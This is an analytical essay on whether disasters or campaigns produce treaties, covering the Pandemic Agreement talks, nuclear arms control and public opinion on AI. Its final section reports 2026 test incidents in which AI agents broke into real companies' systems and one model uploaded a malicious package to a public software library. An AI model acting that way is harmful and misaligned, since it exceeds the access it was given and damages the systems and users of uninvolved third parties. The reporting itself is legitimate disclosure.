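| Chernobyl: notification and assistance, 1986 | 5 | Most countries with nuclear power | Both in force |
| Chernobyl: nuclear safety, 1994 | 98 | Nearly all countries with nuclear power | In force, with regular reviews and no penalties |
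| Bhopal: industrial accidents, 1993 | 103 | Few countries | In force, with about ten members |
| Tsunami: warning system, 2005 | 6 | Most countries around the Indian Ocean | Three regional centres working, Indonesia's buoys broken |
| Covid-19: Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 64, without its annex | Nobody can join yet | Too early to judge |

The two fastest agreements mainly required governments to share information. Those that dealt with how companies or power plants operate took about eight years, except for the convention on safety at sea, whose main requirement was cheap to meet.

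### The Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted daily life in almost every country, but it did not produce a strong treaty. This suggests that a disaster alone is not enough to produce one.

Governments opened talks on a pandemic agreement in December 2021, when the unfair distribution of vaccines was a major grievance. By that April, low-income countries had received about 0.2% of the doses given worldwide. Days before the talks opened, South African scientists had reported the Omicron variant, and many countries banned flights from southern Africa in response. Poorer countries concluded that they could be punished for sharing information about a germ and still receive no vaccines.

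The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2024, when a World Health Organization (WHO) draft recorded that they had not reached consensus. One dispute was over prevention. According to GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025), the United States and the European Union wanted ambitious duties to watch for new diseases, while African countries objected that these would be expensive and unfair. A committee approved the agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it the next day.

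Most of the agreement binds countries only weakly. Under the text in WHO's resolution of May 2025, each country must have plans to prevent pandemics and detect new diseases, but only "subject to the availability of resources". The later articles, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), create a body to help countries carry out their duties, but it must be "non-punitive". Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree, and a member can give notice to leave after two years. Under another article, WHO can't order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. Covid had frightened people, but it had also made many of them hostile to the measures against it, so the negotiators had to reassure them.

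The exception is Article 12, which would create a system for sharing germs and the benefits of studying them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they were making for the disease. They would donate at least half of that and offer WHO the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

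Article 12 leaves the details to an annex, and the agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly has adopted that annex. This sequence protects the countries that expect to supply many of the samples. If they joined before then, they would take on duties to look for dangerous germs while the promise of vaccines was still under negotiation. It also means a dispute over one article delays the whole agreement.

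Once the annex is adopted, the Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Greenup and Morich (2025) warn in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this could take years. The WHO tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after adoption. At that pace, if the annex is adopted in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, nine years after Covid began to spread.

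### What the annex has to settle

Negotiators first have to decide which germs the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system covers. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the draft they discussed in September 2026 included any germ that could keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. They still had to decide whether to add a list of examples and whether to leave out influenza, which has its own sharing system.

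Deciding when a company must promise something in return is harder. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus, and within days the American company Moderna had used it to design a vaccine without needing a sample. If anyone can download sequences freely, a company may never have to sign a contract with WHO, but requiring every user to sign first could slow down research just when speed matters most.

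Suppose 100 laboratories download a new sequence and two of them eventually sell a vaccine. If every laboratory has to sign a full contract before downloading, 98 accept obligations for products they will never make. If only sellers have to sign, WHO must negotiate with two companies that already have the vaccine and can sell every dose to rich countries.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals under consideration in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the countries that supply germs would keep control of the samples and raw data, and users would take on binding obligations early. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access. Both include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, and permanent identifiers that trace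 each sample and its data to their source.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the contract to write now. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, proposed complete standard contracts. The European Union and other industrial countries warned that strict obligations from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. These countries would give WHO more room to negotiate with each manufacturer later.

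Pakistan answered part of this objection in November 2026. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that its delegate, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean countries, distinguished between finding a sequence somewhere and having timely, lawful access that others can trace. The delegate argued that countries would share faster if they could see what they got in return. This is plausible, but traceability works only if most of the large manufacturers take part.

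### The American position

The United States wanted stronger disease surveillance during the earlier talks, but President Trump ordered American negotiators to leave the talks in January 2025 and took the country out of WHO a year later. The United States has also opposed much weaker texts. In September 2026 governments planned to approve a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics by consensus, but the American delegate objected to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to references to the unfinished talks on sharing germs, according to Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*.

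The objection delayed the declaration by less than three weeks. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with only the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against it (allAfrica, *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*, 2026).

The Pandemic Agreement can also take effect without the United States, but it would be less useful. Many of the companies most likely to make the next vaccine are American. They could in principle still sign contracts with WHO, but their government might block exports of the doses. India, which had promised to supply much of the world, held back vaccine exports in 2021 when its own cases rose.

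The remaining countries haven't agreed among themselves, however, so American opposition doesn't explain the delay to the annex. Fletcher reports that Italy objected even to the declaration because it thought WHO was gaining too much power, while the European Union insisted that companies should share technology only voluntarily.

### The talks in 2026

The Assembly was supposed to adopt the annex in May 2026. On 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time. In WHO's news release (2026), its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called for urgency, saying another pandemic was certain to come. The Assembly gave the negotiators until May 2027, with the option of a special session if they finished sooner. Third World Network (2026), which campaigns for developing countries, blamed rich countries for refusing to require a binding contract when a user gets access to a germ or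 its data.

A round of pandemic treaty talks in July ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). In September almost every regional group called for contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026), but the negotiators still didn't agree on the contracts' terms. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026).

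Health workers were fighting an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo during the negotiations (Patnaik, *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, 2026), but the emergency didn't produce a deal either. Some delegations told Third World Network that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, while an architect of the original Pandemic Agreement warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

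The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped lead the original agreement to consensus, returned to help lead the talks. Tedros urged negotiators to accept a workable system and improve it later instead of trying to design a perfect one. African countries repeated that access to germs and the sharing of benefits had to come together. The round ended without an annex, but countries recommitted to finishing it for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

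Governments were already fighting over vaccines in 2021, when public concern about Covid was high. Alarm at home gave rich countries a reason to keep doses for their own citizens. Fading public attention therefore can't be the main cause of the dispute, though it may have removed some of the pressure on governments to compromise.

Governments did complete another agreement after Covid in June 2024, when they amended the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, to create a new top level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect without ratification in September 2025 for every country that had not opted out. The United States rejected them, but they still apply elsewhere.

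### When a crisis changes regulation

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by the historian Edward Balleisen with Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares what governments did after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors wanted to learn how regulation changes after a crisis, so they mostly chose cases in which it did change. The book therefore can't show how often a crisis leads to reform.

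In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen and colleagues note that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant regulatory change. They also note that Congress created a programme to reduce acid rain in 1990 without a crisis to prompt it, which is further evidence against the strict claim that governments act only after disasters.

Responses to crises ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stricter standards, new incentives, greater transparency and reorganised agencies. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, according to the book's *Introduction*. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling also collected revenue from it, and the government afterwards split those jobs between separate bodies. After Fukushima, Japan similarly took nuclear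 regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A regulator with a conflict of interest can miss many kinds of danger, so these reforms could help prevent accidents unlike the ones that prompted them.

Balleisen and colleagues note that crises often reveal new evidence about a risk, which suggests a way to judge whether a response fits the risk. Suppose regulators think there is a 90% chance that a type of plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and a 10% chance that it has one every 50 years. Their average estimate is 0.29% a year. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability of the more dangerous possibility rises to about 69%, and the average estimate rises to 1.4% a year. Rules about five times as demanding might then be reasonable. If the regulators had been certain that the rate was once in 1,000 years, they would have learned nothing from the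 accident about how often accidents happen, and only a change in how much risk people would tolerate could justify stricter rules.

To make this calculation, someone has to find out what the accident revealed. One chapter of the book compares commissions that governments appoint after a disaster with permanent safety boards. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the public is alarmed, and it can learn from small accidents as well as large ones. A temporary commission has to start from scratch while politicians are already demanding new laws.

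Rules made after a disaster can also become less suited to the risk over time, as memories fade but the risk remains. Giannetti (2026) reports that the United States is easing its bank capital rules, while Switzerland, where Credit Suisse failed in 2023, is proposing stricter ones for UBS, which took over Credit Suisse.

### Rules for the last disaster

Critics of making rules after disasters object that governments guard against the kind of disaster they remember. In July 1915 the passenger ship Eastland rolled over beside a dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. Its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts to prepare for a law that Congress had passed partly because of the Titanic. The extra weight wasn't the only cause, since the ship had been unstable for years, but a rule meant for ships that sink slowly at sea had made the Eastland more likely to capsize.

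The tsunami warning system had a similar gap because it monitored for large earthquakes, like the one in 2004. It gave no warning in December 2018, when part of an Indonesian volcano collapsed into the sea and caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people.

The Pandemic Agreement also reflects the last disaster. Its hardest negotiations concern the supply of vaccines, where governments failed most visibly during Covid. Laboratory safety is one of ten items that national prevention plans must cover, but the agreement does not provide for laboratory inspections or require screening of synthetic DNA orders. A fair system for distributing vaccines would help if the next pandemic began with an engineered germ, but it would do little to stop someone from releasing one.

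Rules written in response to one disaster can remain useful. The ice patrol, for example, still warns ships about icebergs. Governments can also widen a narrow agreement later, though this takes time and usually more accidents. The convention on safety at sea now covers fire, cargo and navigation as well as lifeboats.

### Drafts that were already waiting

The speed of some agreements after disasters is also misleading, because specialists had already done much of the work. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on reporting accidents that could affect other countries. The experts who met after Chernobyl used them as a basis for the two conventions and finished their drafts in about four weeks. Governments planning a warning system for the Indian Ocean could copy the one that Pacific countries had run since the 1960s.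 In 2003, Phil Cummins, an Australian seismologist, had urged the Pacific group to extend its work to the Indian Ocean.

The disasters made governments act on proposals they had previously ignored or postponed. Until then, governments had been content to leave the nuclear guidelines voluntary, and nobody had built the warning system that Cummins wanted. This fits the idea of a policy window better than the view that disasters create good rules by themselves or the view that experts could have managed without them.

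Preparation helped much less where the agreement would cost powerful industries money. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments responded in 2011 with a framework for pandemic influenza, under which vaccine manufacturers sign contracts with WHO. Their options include donating 10% of their production in a pandemic and reserving another 10% at affordable prices. The Pandemic Agreement uses almost the same formula. Negotiators therefore had a working model before Covid began, but almost seven years after the outbreak they still disagree about when a company should have to sign a contract.

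## Campaigns that raised public concern before a disaster

Some campaigners have tried to build public pressure for a treaty before a catastrophe happens. The main cases all concern nuclear weapons, so they are an imperfect guide to other hazards. Those campaigners could use photographs and survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki to show what the weapons do. Only a few governments have the weapons, and no consumer industry depends on them. Campaigners concerned about mirror bacteria or superintelligent AI have to describe a disaster that nobody has seen, and they may face opposition from companies as well as armies.

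### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. Tests continued, and their fallout spread around the world.

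Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. The strontium lands on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth. These teeth take up much of their calcium around the time of birth, so one that falls out at seven shows how much strontium a child absorbed about seven years earlier. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science* in November 1961, which showed strontium levels rising during the 1950s. Families eventually sent in about 320,000 teeth. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

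Parents could see a measurement from their own children's bodies, which few campaigns about catastrophic risks can offer. Fallout from nuclear tests was a much smaller danger than nuclear war. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that fallout at its peak in 1963 added roughly 5% to the natural radiation an average person received.

Support for a test ban fluctuated. In 1957 Gallup found that 63% of Americans favoured stopping tests if every other country did, and about half thought fallout was a real danger. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in late 1958 while they negotiated. But by the summer of 1961 Americans favoured resuming tests by about two to one, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

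The negotiators could not agree on how to catch secret underground tests, because a small one could look like an earthquake on distant instruments. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. If instruments detected 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten were secret tests, inspectors visiting seven of the sites at random would have a 53% chance of finding at least one test. With three visits, the chance would be 27%.

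Nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water were easier to detect from outside a country than underground tests, partly because aircraft could collect the debris. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed banning only those easier-to-detect tests, and the Soviet Union refused. Two months later the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war during the thirteen-day crisis that followed. On the day the crisis ended, President Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that a test ban should be a priority. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish a treaty much like the one the Soviet Union had refused.

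The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, so the test ban treaty doesn't show that a campaign can succeed without a focusing event. But the campaign had some influence before the crisis. In 1958, the year the pause in testing began, President Eisenhower told advisers that world opinion was more powerful than hydrogen bombs. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave campaigners most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty. The crisis is probably a better explanation than the campaign for the Soviet Union's change of position.

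Campaigners also helped to get the Partial Test Ban Treaty ratified. In August 1963 Kennedy heard that letters to Congress were running about 15 to 1 against it. Supporters organised advertisements and endorsements, and by September about 80% of Americans approved of the treaty. The Senate consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout that people had feared, although France and China stayed out and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty did not slow weapons development. American military chiefs had supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not adopt a ban on underground tests until 1996, and that ban has not entered into force.

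### The freeze movement and the 1987 missile treaty

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to support disarmament. That year ten American states held referendums on a nuclear freeze, and voters in nine of them supported it.

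The movement was less successful in Washington. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 but approved money for the new MX missile later that month. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

In Western Europe, protesters mainly opposed 572 American missiles that NATO planned to deploy in response to new Soviet ones. Roughly three million people demonstrated in October 1983. The first missiles arrived the following month anyway, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on limiting them.

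Four years later Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors observing the other. The treaty covered only about 4% of their nuclear weapons, but it had more depth than the test ban because it eliminated weapons that both countries had already deployed.

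The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that the protests helped produce this result. In November 1981, after large demonstrations in Europe, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner presents this "zero option" partly as an attempt to calm the protesters. Reagan also softened his language as the freeze campaign grew, saying in an April 1982 radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and telling protesters he was with them. Gorbachev met Western scientists and doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he adopted some of their ideas.

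Other historians give the leaders most of the credit. John Lewis Gaddis stresses Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and Gorbachev's willingness to abandon old Soviet policies. Political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise the weak Soviet economy, which made the arms race increasingly hard to afford. Supporters of Reagan's military build-up also argue that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had deployed missiles to trade for them, so there might have been no treaty if the protesters had stopped the deployment.

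Beth Fischer, another political scientist, argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan had become more conciliatory by January 1984, before Gorbachev took power. She attributes this partly to a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Most people knew nothing about this near miss, but if Fischer is right, it alarmed Reagan and so influenced this treaty too.

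The timing suggests that the protests were not the main cause of the treaty. Talks collapsed when the protests were at their largest, and the treaty came after Gorbachev had replaced leaders who refused similar terms. But the terms he accepted were close to the zero option of 1981, an offer the protests probably helped to bring about. The change of Soviet leader explains why it succeeded in 1987. *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, claims that public pressure influenced every stage of Cold War arms control. That is plausible if "influenced" means only that public pressure contributed in this limited way.

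### A ban without the nuclear powers

The next large campaign, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), concentrated more on diplomats than on crowds. It began in 2007 and brought together hundreds of organisations. ICAN worked with sympathetic governments, which held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. This focus let any country speak on the subject, whether or not it had nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

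The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) had 75 members in November 2026, and another 26 states had signed it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half the world's countries. *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW*, by the American anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, credits much of this to ICAN's persistence. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026)).

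Most members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new treaty adds duties, including bans on threatening to use nuclear weapons and on hosting another country's, but few members had to change much, and the countries that would have to change most can decline to join.

Supporters of the TPNW hope that its growing membership will eventually make nuclear weapons harder to justify. Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) argues that each new member adds political pressure. It also notes that the treaty's membership has grown in roughly the same pattern as that of the biological weapons and non-proliferation treaties at the same age, though with lower totals. This comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union helped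 to create both of those treaties and were founding members.

The prohibition treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed setting up a fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). The mechanism could help people harmed by past tests, whatever the nuclear powers do.

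Even experts sympathetic to the treaty doubt that it has influenced the nuclear powers much. In its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association credited the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats and testing but said it had not put enough pressure on nuclear-armed states to disarm. The association asked members to focus on getting the United States, Russia and China to negotiate limits.

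### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired ten months earlier. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to Devyatkin (2026). Strategic weapons are mainly the long-range ones that the two countries could use against each other's territory. Inspections under the treaty had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

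In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted one that also included China and covered Russia's shorter-range weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Officials reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, but the American official responsible for arms control said, "I know of no such agreement" (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia*, 2026).

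Nothing binding had replaced New START by early December 2026. In September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The statement did repeat Reagan's phrase from the freeze years, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", though neither the treaty he signed nor the limits that followed it are still in force.

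The three countries also set no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China has little reason to hurry, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

Most Americans say they are concerned about nuclear conflict when pollsters ask. Issues & Insights' *As U.S.-Russia Nuke Deal Expires* (2026) reports a February poll in which 27% of respondents were very concerned about nuclear conflict involving the United States, Russia or China, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Their views on what governments should do depend heavily on the question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* describes the survey with the largest majority,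 which was commissioned by two groups that favour arms control. Verasight's *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* (2026) reports a third poll.

| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, January | A new deal with Russia to keep or lower the limits | 91% in favour |
| Issues & Insights, February | The better way to prevent a nuclear conflict | 38% arms control, 35% military strength, 27% unsure |
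| Verasight, March | Expanding the American arsenal | 39% opposed, 28% in favour, 25% neutral, 8% unsure |

Many of the 91% probably have no firm view and agree that a deal sounds sensible. When a pollster offers military strength as an alternative, support for arms control falls below half.

Few people took action over the end of New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026), a joint appeal by sixteen organisations produced more than 70,000 letters to Congress, or about 130 per member, from about 16,000 people. The 1982 anti-nuclear rally in New York may have drawn sixty times as many people. Democrats introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate, but he faced little risk from voters if he ignored them.

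Low public concern made it easier to let New START lapse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, when few voters were thinking about nuclear weapons either. By the time it lapsed, Russia had invaded Ukraine and China had enlarged its arsenal, so both Washington and Moscow had new reasons to dislike the terms. Some specialists also doubt that the lapse matters much. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, points out that the treaty had not stopped Putin from making nuclear threats. Its purpose, however, was to cap the number of weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it for the United States, warned senators that if both countries abandoned the caps, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

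### Splitting the parties

Alarm can make one party adopt a cause and the other reject it. In 1983, most House Democrats voted for the nuclear freeze resolution and most Republicans voted against it. This is a particular problem for treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Suppose each party has 50 senators, and a treaty would pass with 70 votes, 45 from one party and 25 from the other. If a campaign wins over the remaining five in the first party but loses ten in the second, the treaty fails with 65.

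Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested one cause of such splits in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Americans read a scientific forecast that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The Republicans who doubted the danger seem to have been reacting partly to the proposed remedy, so frightening them more might only have increased their resistance.

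Campaigners can answer that this is a reason to choose remedies and messengers carefully rather than keep quiet. Republicans and Democrats can agree on nuclear limits when their leaders aren't fighting over the subject. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative survey, 86% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats wanted to accept Putin's offer, and the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 after a Republican president had signed it. These figures are weaker evidence of what would happen if a campaign made nuclear limits a major election issue.

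### Fixing the part people can see

A frightened public may be satisfied once the most visible part of a hazard disappears. After the test ban removed the fallout and the mushroom clouds, public interest in nuclear weapons collapsed, even though the arsenals were growing.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They asked people to act as policymakers and decide whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a much weaker measure, which signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. In one experiment, about 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but only about 55% did when the weaker measure was also available, even though they could choose both. The weaker measure apparently gave some of them hope of solving the problem cheaply.

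The same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they explained how little the weaker measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Campaigners can therefore accept a partial treaty while being honest about what it leaves out. They can also say that the alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty, and that children were better off without the fallout. Some of the campaigners kept working on underground tests. In 1989 a mass movement in Soviet Kazakhstan forced the government to cancel many of that year's tests, and the test site there closed in 1991. But this was a new movement, a generation later, and it began after radioactive gas had leaked from an underground test.

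### Tiring people out

Fear is also hard to maintain. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven short messages and exercises about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that used frightening facts to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. Participants could also get trees planted by doing a tedious task on a screen, but none of the eleven approaches made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

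This suggests that spreading alarm is easier than getting people to make an effort. The researchers didn't directly test fatigue, because they measured everyone's response immediately rather than after months of warnings.

Campaigners have better evidence that frightening messages can persuade people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people, mostly from studies of health and safety messages. The average person who received a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, as measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The paper found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. They worked better when they told people what they could do, and when people needed to act only once.

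During a short period of alarm, people may vote in a referendum or write to a senator before a ratification vote, but they are unlikely to watch over a treaty for decades. Campaigners can therefore reasonably aim to use that alarm to win rules that last after it fades. Whether the rules last depends heavily on their terms for extension and withdrawal. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021. Keeping binding limits after that required a new agreement, when few voters were asking for one. The INF Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice. The United States did so in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

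## Artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026: wide worry, low priority

Campaigners against nuclear weapons found it hard to keep people worried. Most Americans already worry about AI, but far fewer count it among the issues that decide their vote. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Governments have since issued declarations, opened talks and drafted laws, but almost none of this is binding yet.

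### Worried, but voting on prices

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A larger share, 86%, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

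AI mattered much less to them as voters. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war also topped Gallup's ranking.

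If the two samples are comparable, at least 38% of Americans fear for human survival but don't count AI among the issues that matter most to their vote. The made-up poll at the start had the same pattern, with most people worried about a hazard and hardly anyone putting it first.

The 35% is still a large share, but respondents could name several issues. The shares for these five alone add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three. Far fewer would probably choose AI if they could name only one.

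Opinion of AI is more favourable outside the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People can feel positive about a technology and still want rules for it, but a campaign that depends on public fear may be less effective in these countries.

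### Data centres

AI influenced the midterm elections mainly through local disputes over building data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having a data centre in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed.

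People usually object to a data centre because of electricity bills, water use or noise, rather than fear of losing control of AI. Blocking one may only move it to the next county, and a carefully tested model can need as much electricity as a dangerous one.

The two causes could still help each other. Opponents of data centres could give politicians a reason to confront AI companies, much as people living near proposed missile sites added to the pressure for the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But these opponents might lose interest once a company agreed to pay for its own power station.

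### When the worry began

Older polls suggest that general unease about AI rose first. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022. The figure was 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 50% in 2025.

Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell and then rose. When the pollster YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, 46% said yes in April 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher, but its poll asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The wording must explain some of the difference, but the rest suggests that this fear grew between mid-2025 and September 2026.

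The summer's incidents don't seem to have changed people's overall view of AI much, apparently because most of those inclined to dislike it already did. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

### The incidents of summer 2026

During an OpenAI test, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

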